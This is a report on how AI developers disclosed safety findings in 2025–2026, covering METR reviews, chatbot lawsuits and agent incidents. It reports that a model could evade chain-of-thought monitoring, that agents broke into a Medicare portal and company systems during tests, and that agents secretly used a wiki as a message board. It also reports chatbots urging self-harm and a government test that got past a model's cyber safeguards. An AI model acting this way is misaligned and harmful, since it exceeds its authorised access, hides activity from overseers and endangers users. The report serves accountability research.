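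METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw some of the private material behind the survey. METR disclosed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one of the five had not directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called the sentence in the risk report inaccurate and suggested saying that 15 participants thought the chance was below 50% and one had not directly answered.

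Even the corrected version is weaker than it appears. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as under 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have counted as a no. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a high risk, which could reduce the number of such answers but not increase it. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

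This looks more like overstatement than concealment, since Anthropic had already published the five answers in the system card. METR expected the company to correct the sentence. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report.

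Anthropic had a motive to read the survey optimistically. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original safety policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because crossing a threshold could force a costly slowdown. According to Gallagher, he added that he did not believe this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable calls.

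### When the card contains the bad news

OpenAI reported a result against its own interest when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI monitors this text for signs of misbehavior. In a passage of the system card quoted by The Stack, OpenAI wrote that Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in how well this monitoring works compared with earlier models. It added that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

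OpenAI noted that the finding came largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. These caveats limit the finding but don't hide it, so the right mark is "reported". OpenAI had reason to play down the finding, because it has said that monitoring the chain of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behavior.

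OpenAI's blog post about the same model was less candid. As Gizmodo noted, OpenAI wrote that it would deploy Astra "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring". That may be true, but a reader who saw only the post would not learn that the monitoring had become less reliable. Exxon's scientists and ExxonMobil's advertisements similarly reached different audiences, although OpenAI published its finding in ordinary language when it released the model. The procedure is worth applying to a developer's announcements as well as its system cards.

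### Reviewers who see the unredacted report

Companies sometimes black out parts of a safety report before they publish it. Outside reviewers can judge whether the hidden text would change the conclusion only if they have read it. METR has done such reviews for Anthropic since 2025, when it read both redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's first report on sabotage by its models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five redactions in the report on Opus 4.6, four of which Anthropic had labeled as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR considered the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text was relevant to any of METR's own disagreements. It thought that publishing the passages would harm the company somewhat without significantly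 improving public understanding, although some information from one of them could safely be published. The hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

That is good evidence that the redactions did not mislead anyone, but it covers only what Anthropic wrote and then blacked out. METR also learned things in private correspondence that were not in the report, and it did not review whether Anthropic should have included them. For example, an automated check for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic had people review those environments, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had flaws and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. Neither omission seems sinister, but checking the redactions alone would not have revealed them.

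METR was not fully independent either, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. When Anthropic checked the review before publication, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. Two things make the veto less worrying. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR also published its reviews of both the original and the revised report, so readers can see that it dropped two significant and six minor objections after Anthropic made changes.

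Other developers have since allowed similar access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers can easily check whether a future review includes such a statement, so its absence would be informative.

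Such reviews still depend largely on the companies' consent. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### Government institutes that test the same model

Government testers can produce their own findings, so they do not need to see the developer's. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. In about ten hours of manual testing, UK AISI found a general way past the model's safeguards on cyberattacks. The American center saw the model keep making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI published both results in the system card, and the second fits poorly with its reassurance about long-range autonomy.

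Outside tests can also make a model look less dangerous. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of the 15 simulated network attacks that OpenAI built, but it solved none of the challenges in one set from Irregular, a private security company. OpenAI still treated the model as High risk.

A government test cannot show what the developer knew before it received the result. If an institute finds a danger that the card does not mention, the developer may have missed it or hidden it. But once the institute has told the company, there is a record of what the company was told and when, which is the kind of evidence that made the tobacco cases so strong. The GPT-5.3-Codex example is weaker because the results appear in OpenAI's own summary. When an institute publishes its own report, readers can compare it with the card.

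### What transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on how much they disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant fall from the year before.

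Part of the fall may come from the method. The researchers raised the standard for several indicators and added four companies they had not scored before. Two of the four, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, scored only 14 each. Without them the average would be about 45:

(13 × 40 − 2 × 14) / 11 ≈ 45

Stanford HAI reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. This is hard to reconcile with the framework xAI published in August 2025, so the finding about xAI may depend on which model and documents the researchers counted. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose this in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and say they finalized the scores before he started.

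A low score is a fair criticism of a company's openness, but it does not show that the company is hiding a bad result. A company with a high score may still be hiding one, because developers earn points for publishing certain kinds of information, and the index cannot compare that information with their private files. A developer that ran 50 safety tests and published 49 could score as well as one that published them all. An index would also have missed the error in Anthropic's survey, which METR found only because it could ask the company about individual answers.

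## What chatbot lawsuits allege that companies knew

Families who sue a chatbot company can get its files through discovery, without the consent that METR needed from Anthropic. But few of these cases have produced much internal evidence, so most claims about what the companies knew still come from the plaintiffs.

### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
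| Complaint | What the plaintiff accuses the company of | Nobody has tested it, and lawyers pick the most damaging facts |
| Ruling that lets a case proceed | The accusations would support a legal claim if they were true | The judge assumes that they are true |
| Sworn testimony | What a witness says under penalty of perjury | The witness may misremember or have a grudge |
| Internal document | What someone at the company wrote, and usually when | The writer may be wrong, and managers may not have read it |
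| Verdict, court finding or formal admission | The facts that the legal claim required | Those facts may not include knowledge |

The table lists evidence roughly from weakest to strongest. Testimony and documents work best together, because a witness can say who received a memo and the memo can confirm what the witness remembers. An unredacted complaint still consists of one side's allegations, but any company records it quotes deserve more weight than its arguments.

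The company's replies should be read with the same care, because a press statement is not made under oath and a formal answer, like the complaint, is a lawyer's argument.

A settlement usually doesn't establish what a company knew, since the company may pay to avoid legal costs or bad publicity. A verdict may not establish it either, because a family could win on strict liability or negligence without showing that anyone at the company knew of the danger.

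The word "knew" can also refer to three different things in these cases:

- a general risk, such as that some people become dependent on chatbots;
- a defect, meaning that a particular product behaves dangerously in a way someone has identified;
- one user's danger, meaning that a particular person may be about to come to harm.

Research papers can reveal the first, tests and complaints can reveal the second, and a user's messages can reveal the third. Proving one does not prove the others.

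### Garcia and the warnings inside Google

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

The *Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out the alleged warnings. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google and wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November to found Character Technologies, which launched its chatbots about a year later. In August 2024,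 Google licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge. The judge compared the claim with earlier cases about banks whose customers had committed fraud. Ignoring odd activity in an account is not enough to show that a bank knew of the fraud. But an appeals court held that knowledge could be inferred in a case where a Wells Fargo investigator had examined the accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was happening. The judge found Google's situation closer to that of Wells Fargo, because Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed defects in LaMDA. At that stage of the case, the judge had to take the allegation as true.

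The warnings are better evidence of a general risk than of a defect in Character.AI. They concerned a model that Google had declined to release, and the suggestion that Character.AI's model was first built at Google was made "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a plaintiff suspects but cannot confirm. The quoted concern also comes from an academic paper that Timnit Gebru said Google had ordered her not to publish. The paper was published in 2021, so anyone could read it by the time Character.AI launched.

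Google's refusal to release LaMDA also suggests that it took the concern seriously. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done since 2021 to fix the problem. If Google believed the fixes were adequate, it may not have known that the later product was defective.

The founders are in a weaker position because Google had turned down their own request. Garcia alleged that they formed the company to bypass Google's safety rules. If the record supports her claim, it would show who was warned and roughly when. But Google's refusal was a judgment about risk, which is weaker evidence than a test result.

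Google told Law360 that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Character.AI pointed to recent safety updates and said the judge had not ruled on all its arguments, according to Futurism.

No court tested these claims further, because the companies and founders agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The parents had accused the companies of "knowingly" exposing minors to an unsafe product, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

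### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026, with parts of its complaint blacked out. On October 7, Attorney General Russell Coleman filed the full text. It describes chatbots that encouraged users to injure themselves, stop eating or end their lives in 2025, according to The Indian Express.

The best evidence of knowledge in that account is a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help center that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged suicide. Garcia had sued five months earlier, so the company had good reason to treat such a report as a possible defect. The email does not show who read it or what they did next. This was organizational silence if the help center never passed the email on, or a risk left unstudied if safety staff received it and did not check how often chatbots did this.

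The other chats are harder to use because nobody has explained how they came about. If Kentucky's investigators produced them while testing the app, they are evidence of a defect, but not evidence that the company had seen it. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried and failed to reproduce the behavior. This is weak evidence about how the app behaved in 2025, because the company had since added crisis tools and restricted minors' chats.

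Kentucky contrasts these conversations with the company's public image. LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company over child safety* reports that the state accused Character.AI of marketing its chatbots as harmless interactive entertainment. But the most explicit charge of concealment, quoted by The Record, concerns data practices rather than research on self-harm. The state alleges that the company and its founders hid how they collected children's data and used it to improve the model.

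The company told WKMS that user safety was its highest priority and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for users under 18 in the US (*Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026). That step counts in the company's favor, though it also suggests that it had recognized a risk to minors by then.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Five days after Kentucky filed the full complaint, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it together, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Those claims included an investigation by a coalition from 46 states and territories. A Russian report, *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026), says officials alleged that the chatbots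 encouraged minors to hide self-harm, and that the company disputes their account of its safety.

Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, but states can often keep enforcing their consumer protection laws. If a single deal covered all the claims, a court would be much less likely to decide what the company knew.

Character.AI planned to license its technology to Disney and sell its platform to another buyer. The platform sale would include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the platform sale on privacy grounds.

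By December 3, 2026, Character.AI was seeking approval for two sales totaling $44.7 million. The hearing was due the following week, but state attorneys general and a court-appointed privacy watchdog asked to delay it by seven days, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026).

The sale has already revealed that the company gave internal risk scores to users it flagged, so it had a way of identifying people who might be in danger or might be dangerous. The scores do not show that an employee looked at any given account. Their value as evidence depends on what triggered them and what staff did about high scores.

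The states also allege that the company gave bidders information about its safety failures and legal liabilities that it has not disclosed to the court, the states or users, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026). If that information includes test results deliberately withheld from users, they would be the closest thing to a suppressed finding in the record on Character.AI. But sellers routinely give bidders confidential information, and what these bidders received may be only a list of complaints and lawsuits.

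Many likely witnesses have left the company, as Disney hired 66 of its 86 employees, including the former chief executive. Former employees could probably explain the risk scores better than the files can. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that the judge let the sale process go ahead without approving the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, so lawyers may still be able to pursue them.

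### Raine and the claims about GPT-4o

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. Their lawsuit alleges all three kinds of knowledge.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o to about a week so that it could launch in May 2024, just ahead of a Google event. In July 2024, The Washington Post had reported similar criticism from employees, and a company spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners". If the missing tests would have covered long conversations with distressed users, the allegation describes a risk that OpenAI didn't study rather than a result it hid. The schedule alone would not show that OpenAI avoided those tests because it feared the results, since wanting to beat a competitor explains the hurry equally well.

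On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had learned over time that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. OpenAI thus admitted a defect but did not say when it first noticed it. An internal test that showed the defect before Adam's death would matter far more than the length of the testing period, particularly if staff had sent the results to the people who approved public safety claims.

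In an amended complaint that October, the family alleged that OpenAI had loosened its safeguards on purpose. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told the model to stay in such conversations without encouraging self-harm, and in February 2025 it moved suicide from its list of forbidden subjects to a list of situations requiring special care.

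OpenAI may have had a good reason for the change, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, and a model that keeps talking can direct them to help. It also published the 2024 and 2025 rules in its Model Spec, a rulebook for the model's behavior, so critics could read and dispute the policy. But outsiders could not see whether OpenAI had tested the effect of the change on vulnerable users.

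The third claim is about Adam himself. The complaint says that OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If those scores were well calibrated, at least 20 of the 23 were probably about self-harm. But an automated flag is closer to the bank's odd account activity than to the Wells Fargo investigator's conclusion. Actual knowledge would be much easier to prove if an employee had read the messages, as employees reportedly did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

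OpenAI denied the allegations. In court papers quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it said that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If so, that is evidence that the safeguards worked at least some of the time, but it also means the system repeatedly detected that he might be at risk.

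### Later suits against OpenAI

Families and users have since filed many more suits, including four wrongful-death cases in November 2025. Several mainly challenge the product's design, which plaintiffs can do without proving what managers knew.

One recent case depends more on what the company allegedly knew about a single user. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age and that he asked it about ending his life on March 30. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI did not alert them or the authorities in the 23 days before his death.

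The family's case does not depend on the disputed history of GPT-4o, because OpenAI withdrew that model from its consumer app on February 13, more than six weeks before the March conversation. By then the company had published its estimates of how many users show suicidal signs, so it knew of the general risk. In September 2025, Sam Altman had written that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a minor having suicidal thoughts. Whether OpenAI broke that promise may depend on whether its systems had identified Mathias as a minor and had a way to reach his parents.

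His parents' lawyers filed the suit in October 2026 together with two others. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the plaintiffs in those cases, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Claims like theirs would be stronger if discovery showed that OpenAI had detected similar cases before it published its first estimates.

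Another family's suit concerns medication advice rather than self-harm. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text in OpenAI's Model Spec, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has less force. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. This is evidence that OpenAI knew of a remedy, but it doesn't show what the company knew about the danger. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the daughter had used a model it has since discontinued.

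The medication case joined a coordinated group of claims over GPT-4o. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on what OpenAI knew in any of these cases.

### The Gemini suit

In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the suicide of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old Florida man. He alleges that Gemini, Google's chatbot, drew his son into a delusion and encouraged his death, and that Google knew the product was unsafe for vulnerable people.

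Google had at least one public warning, in November 2024, when Gemini told a student in Michigan to die. Google said that the reply had broken its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. That reply is evidence of a possible defect, but not of the one Gavalas describes, in which a chatbot sustains a delusion over weeks. Tests of long conversations would be more relevant.

Google said that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. It also said that its models generally handle such conversations well but are not perfect. OpenAI made a similar defense, and in both cases the number of referrals matters less than what the chatbot said between them.

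### Meta's messages about romantic chatbots

In January 2026, New Mexico made public some of the messages that Meta employees had written, as part of its child-safety case against the company. In one from January 2024, Ravi Sinha, who led child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that portrayed people under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of safety, agreed that this would sexualize minors.

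Sinha's objection in these messages was about adults talking to underage characters, though critics sometimes treat the messages as proof that Meta approved sexual conversations with children. Other messages concerned teenagers' access to chatbots. According to the state, staff had pressed for parental controls, and one employee wrote that managers had attributed the refusal to Mark Zuckerberg. That would be good evidence that a concern reached people with authority, though the employee was reporting the decision secondhand.

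Meta accused the state of quoting selectively. It said the documents showed that Zuckerberg had given instructions to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to prevent adults from creating underage romantic ones. His reported instructions are consistent with part of what the safety staff wanted, so the messages do not show that he rejected all their advice.

A separate Meta document had leaked in August 2025. *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States In Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* describes it as authorizing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children as young as eight. This description comes from the officials' letter, and no court has tested it. Reuters, which obtained the document, reported that it allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the passages were mistakes that contradicted its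 policies, and removed them.

The leaked rules are strong evidence of what Meta's staff had written down as acceptable but weaker evidence of what the chatbots did, and they do not measure harm. New Mexico's $375 million verdict found that Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms, but it did not separately establish what executives knew about chatbots.

### The claims side by side

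| Case | Alleged knowledge | Since | Evidence | Public statement at issue | Company's reply | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia (Character.AI) | Google had refused to release similar technology for safety reasons | 2021 | Complaint | App rated suitable from age 12 until August 2024 | Pointed to new safety features | Settled, no finding |
| Garcia (Google) | Staff had identified dangers in LaMDA | 2021 | Complaint | None central to the claim | Separate company, no part in the app | Settled, no finding |
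| Kentucky (Character.AI) | A chatbot had urged a user to die by suicide | March 2025 | Complaint quoting an email | Harmless entertainment | Safety is its highest priority | No known ruling; company bankrupt |
| Raine (OpenAI) | Testing was short and safeguards were looser | May 2024 | Complaint and published rules | "Didn't cut corners" | Denies the claims, blames misuse | No known finding |
| Habib (OpenAI) | A 15-year-old was asking about suicide | March 2026 | Complaint | Altman's promise to try to contact parents | No known answer in court | No known ruling |
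| Gavalas (Google) | Gemini was unsafe for vulnerable users | By November 2024 | Complaint and a publicized chat | Gemini's policies bar encouraging self-harm | Gemini gave crisis referrals | No known finding |
| New Mexico (Meta) | Safety staff objected to romantic chatbots | January 2024 | Internal messages | Policies bar sexualizing children | State quoted selectively | Verdict on platform safety, none specifically on chatbots |

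### Which explanation fits

Few of these allegations describe a suppressed finding. Google's reports on LaMDA might count as one if they contained test results that the company withheld while publicly denying the danger, but Garcia's case ended before anyone showed that. The information Character.AI gave bidders might also count. OpenAI's knowledge that safeguards weaken in long conversations would be a stronger example if the company had measured the problem well before August 2025.

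The claim about GPT-4o's shortened testing describes a failure to study risks, as does Kentucky's accusation that Character.AI ran an "uncontrolled experiment" on its users. The Gemini suit probably does too. In each case the company had some warning of a general risk, but nobody has yet produced an internal test of the defect that allegedly caused harm.

OpenAI seems to have openly accepted a known risk when it changed the Model Spec. The company published the rules, so the dispute is about whether its choice was reasonable, but publishing them does not excuse skipping research on their effects.

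The Meta messages don't fit neatly into any of these. If the state's account is right, managers heard the objections and accepted at least some of the risk, but parents learned of the debate only when outsiders published the documents. Meta would have been downplaying the risk if, during that debate, it was assuring parents that its chatbots were suitable for teenagers.

Like the Tumbler Ridge case, the claims about Adam Raine and Mathias Habib each concern danger in an individual case rather than a finding about the product. Figures on how often OpenAI's systems flag a minor, how often an employee reads the messages, and how long it takes to alert someone would be a finding about the product. Withholding those figures could be suppression if the company has them and they are bad, but if it never collected them, the risk is unstudied.

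## How long AI companies took to disclose incidents in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers learned that their agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had entered other organizations' systems. These incidents left dated records, so outsiders can often calculate how long a company took to disclose an incident after learning of it.

### Which delays count

Five dates matter:

1. when the event happened;
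2. when the company learned of it;
3. when the company told those affected;
4. when it told a government;
5. when the public knew.

A company cannot conceal something that nobody there has noticed. A late discovery therefore points to weak monitoring, and only the time after the discovery counts toward concealment:

detection lag = date the company learned − date of the event

disclosure lag = date the company told someone − date it learned

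How long a company takes to disclose an incident depends on the audience. Telling those affected is usually most urgent, because they can fix the weakness that let the agent in.

Measuring disclosure time from the date of discovery favors companies that never read their logs, which is the incentive Wagner described for chemicals. A company that takes a long time to detect an incident is blameless only if it wasn't trying to avoid finding out.

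### Five incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents happened in tests by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular says they were all one issue and that it told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates them all to May, but Anthropic's own account goes back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI also had breaches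 in Irregular's tests, but the table covers only OpenAI's two best-documented incidents.

| Incident | Happened | Company learned | Told those affected | Told a government | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10 | September 24 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | | | July 16 (attack), later in July (OpenAI's role) |
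| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | Late July | | | July 30 |
| Meta, an outside service | May | Late July | | | August 5 |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | | | September 18 |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. In the US, the access took place on June 18.

| Incident | Detection lag (days) | Disclosure lag to those affected (days) | Disclosure lag to the public (days) |
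|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 54 | 29 | 43 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 7–9 | | 11 at most |
| Anthropic | 82–120 | | 0–9 |
| Meta | 51–91 | | 5–15 |
| Google | 51–91 | | 49–59 |

In these ranges, late July means July 21 to 31, and April or May means any day in those months. The ranges are also based on the assumption that the three companies first learned of the problem from Irregular. If one had found it earlier, its disclosure lag would be longer.

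OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident quickly, but this is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and people were looking for the culprit. Anthropic quickly reported its first three cases but later disclosed a fourth, and it is unclear when the company learned of that one.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the Australian government spent on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records.

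OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review older training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives August 11, possibly because of a time zone difference.

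At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia, which runs the portal, receives security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach.

The government was also slow. The prime minister's office did not hear until September 19, and the public did not hear until September 24. An official at Services Australia had planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. OpenAI is clearly responsible for the first 29 days of the 43-day delay in telling the public, and the government shares responsibility for the other 14.

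Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts." It apologized in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on September 28, 2026, and said it should have handled its response better.

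Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave two explanations to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The second explanation is closer to organizational silence, at least if nobody thought to tell the executives who deal with governments.

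The extra month did not produce an accurate notice, which weakens the first explanation. In its September 10 email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of the month, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the earlier version had already reached the Australian minister responsible for the agency in a September 18 briefing.

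Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for roughly three weeks. Altman either knew too and missed an obvious chance to mention it, or had not been told about a breach at a foreign government.

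Still, OpenAI reported the breach voluntarily. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. That view favors OpenAI, but it is consistent with the government's records, which show that the agency started investigating only after the email. General Motors, by contrast, kept a known defect out of its recall process for well over a year and misled its regulator.

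OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. Its agents had retrieved system settings and logs from a crime statistics office in New South Wales, as well as settings and aggregate survey results from a health agency in Victoria. The material they retrieved from a national health institute appears to have been public already. OpenAI identified all of this in mid-August, but it is unclear when the company told each body.

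### What the Australian inquiries have found

OpenAI explained itself at the parliamentary hearings, but little emerged about who had made the decisions. Government agencies finished a separate "rapid review" in November and made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider making incident reports mandatory, with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

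It did not release the review itself. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he had promised in September that investigators would look into why government systems missed the breach. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", which is hard to assess without seeing it.

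Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not mean that OpenAI acted lawfully.

The most useful evidence on timing is the emails and text messages that a minister tabled on November 23. They show almost hour by hour how the notice moved through the government. It is much less clear what happened inside OpenAI between August 12 and September 10, including who decided to wait and whether anyone objected.

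### Google's Gemini

Google took longer to disclose its incident than OpenAI took to disclose its Medicare incident. In May, Gemini entered the systems of three companies during one of Irregular's tests, reportedly without taking any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google did not confirm the breaches until September 18, after a Wall Street Journal report (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*).

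Google said it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering, said that the model had stopped in all three cases and that "we ensured the three entities were made aware." A spokesperson said Google had also notified authorities. The reports give no dates for either notice, so it is unclear how long Google took to give them. Neither the three companies nor the authorities are known to have commented.

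The model stopped, which counts in Google's favor. But by then it had entered real companies' systems, so the limits on the test had failed even if the model's training worked. The result would also have interested people outside those three companies, including anyone deciding how far to trust Gemini with internet access.

By August 5, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breaches from the same tests. As in Dye's model, most outsiders did not know that Google had anything to disclose, so they had no reason to read its silence as bad news.

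Google's explanation suggests that it chose not to disclose the breaches publicly, so this is a suppressed finding in the same sense as the earlier cases. It is a fairly mild one, because Google says it told those affected and the authorities, and no public denial of the breaches has emerged.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, as a message board for about two months. Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents did not break in. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits. The agents continued after moderators began deleting the pages in June.

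OpenAI acknowledged the incident on September 5, after a press report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It did not say when it had learned of the incident, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it took to disclose it. Independent researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from people or systems linked to OpenAI web addresses. They inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, the delay began no later than the date of those visits.

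Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't address the claim about executives. If the employees are right, this is a clearer case of suppression than the Medicare case, because people with authority had decided to keep the incident secret.

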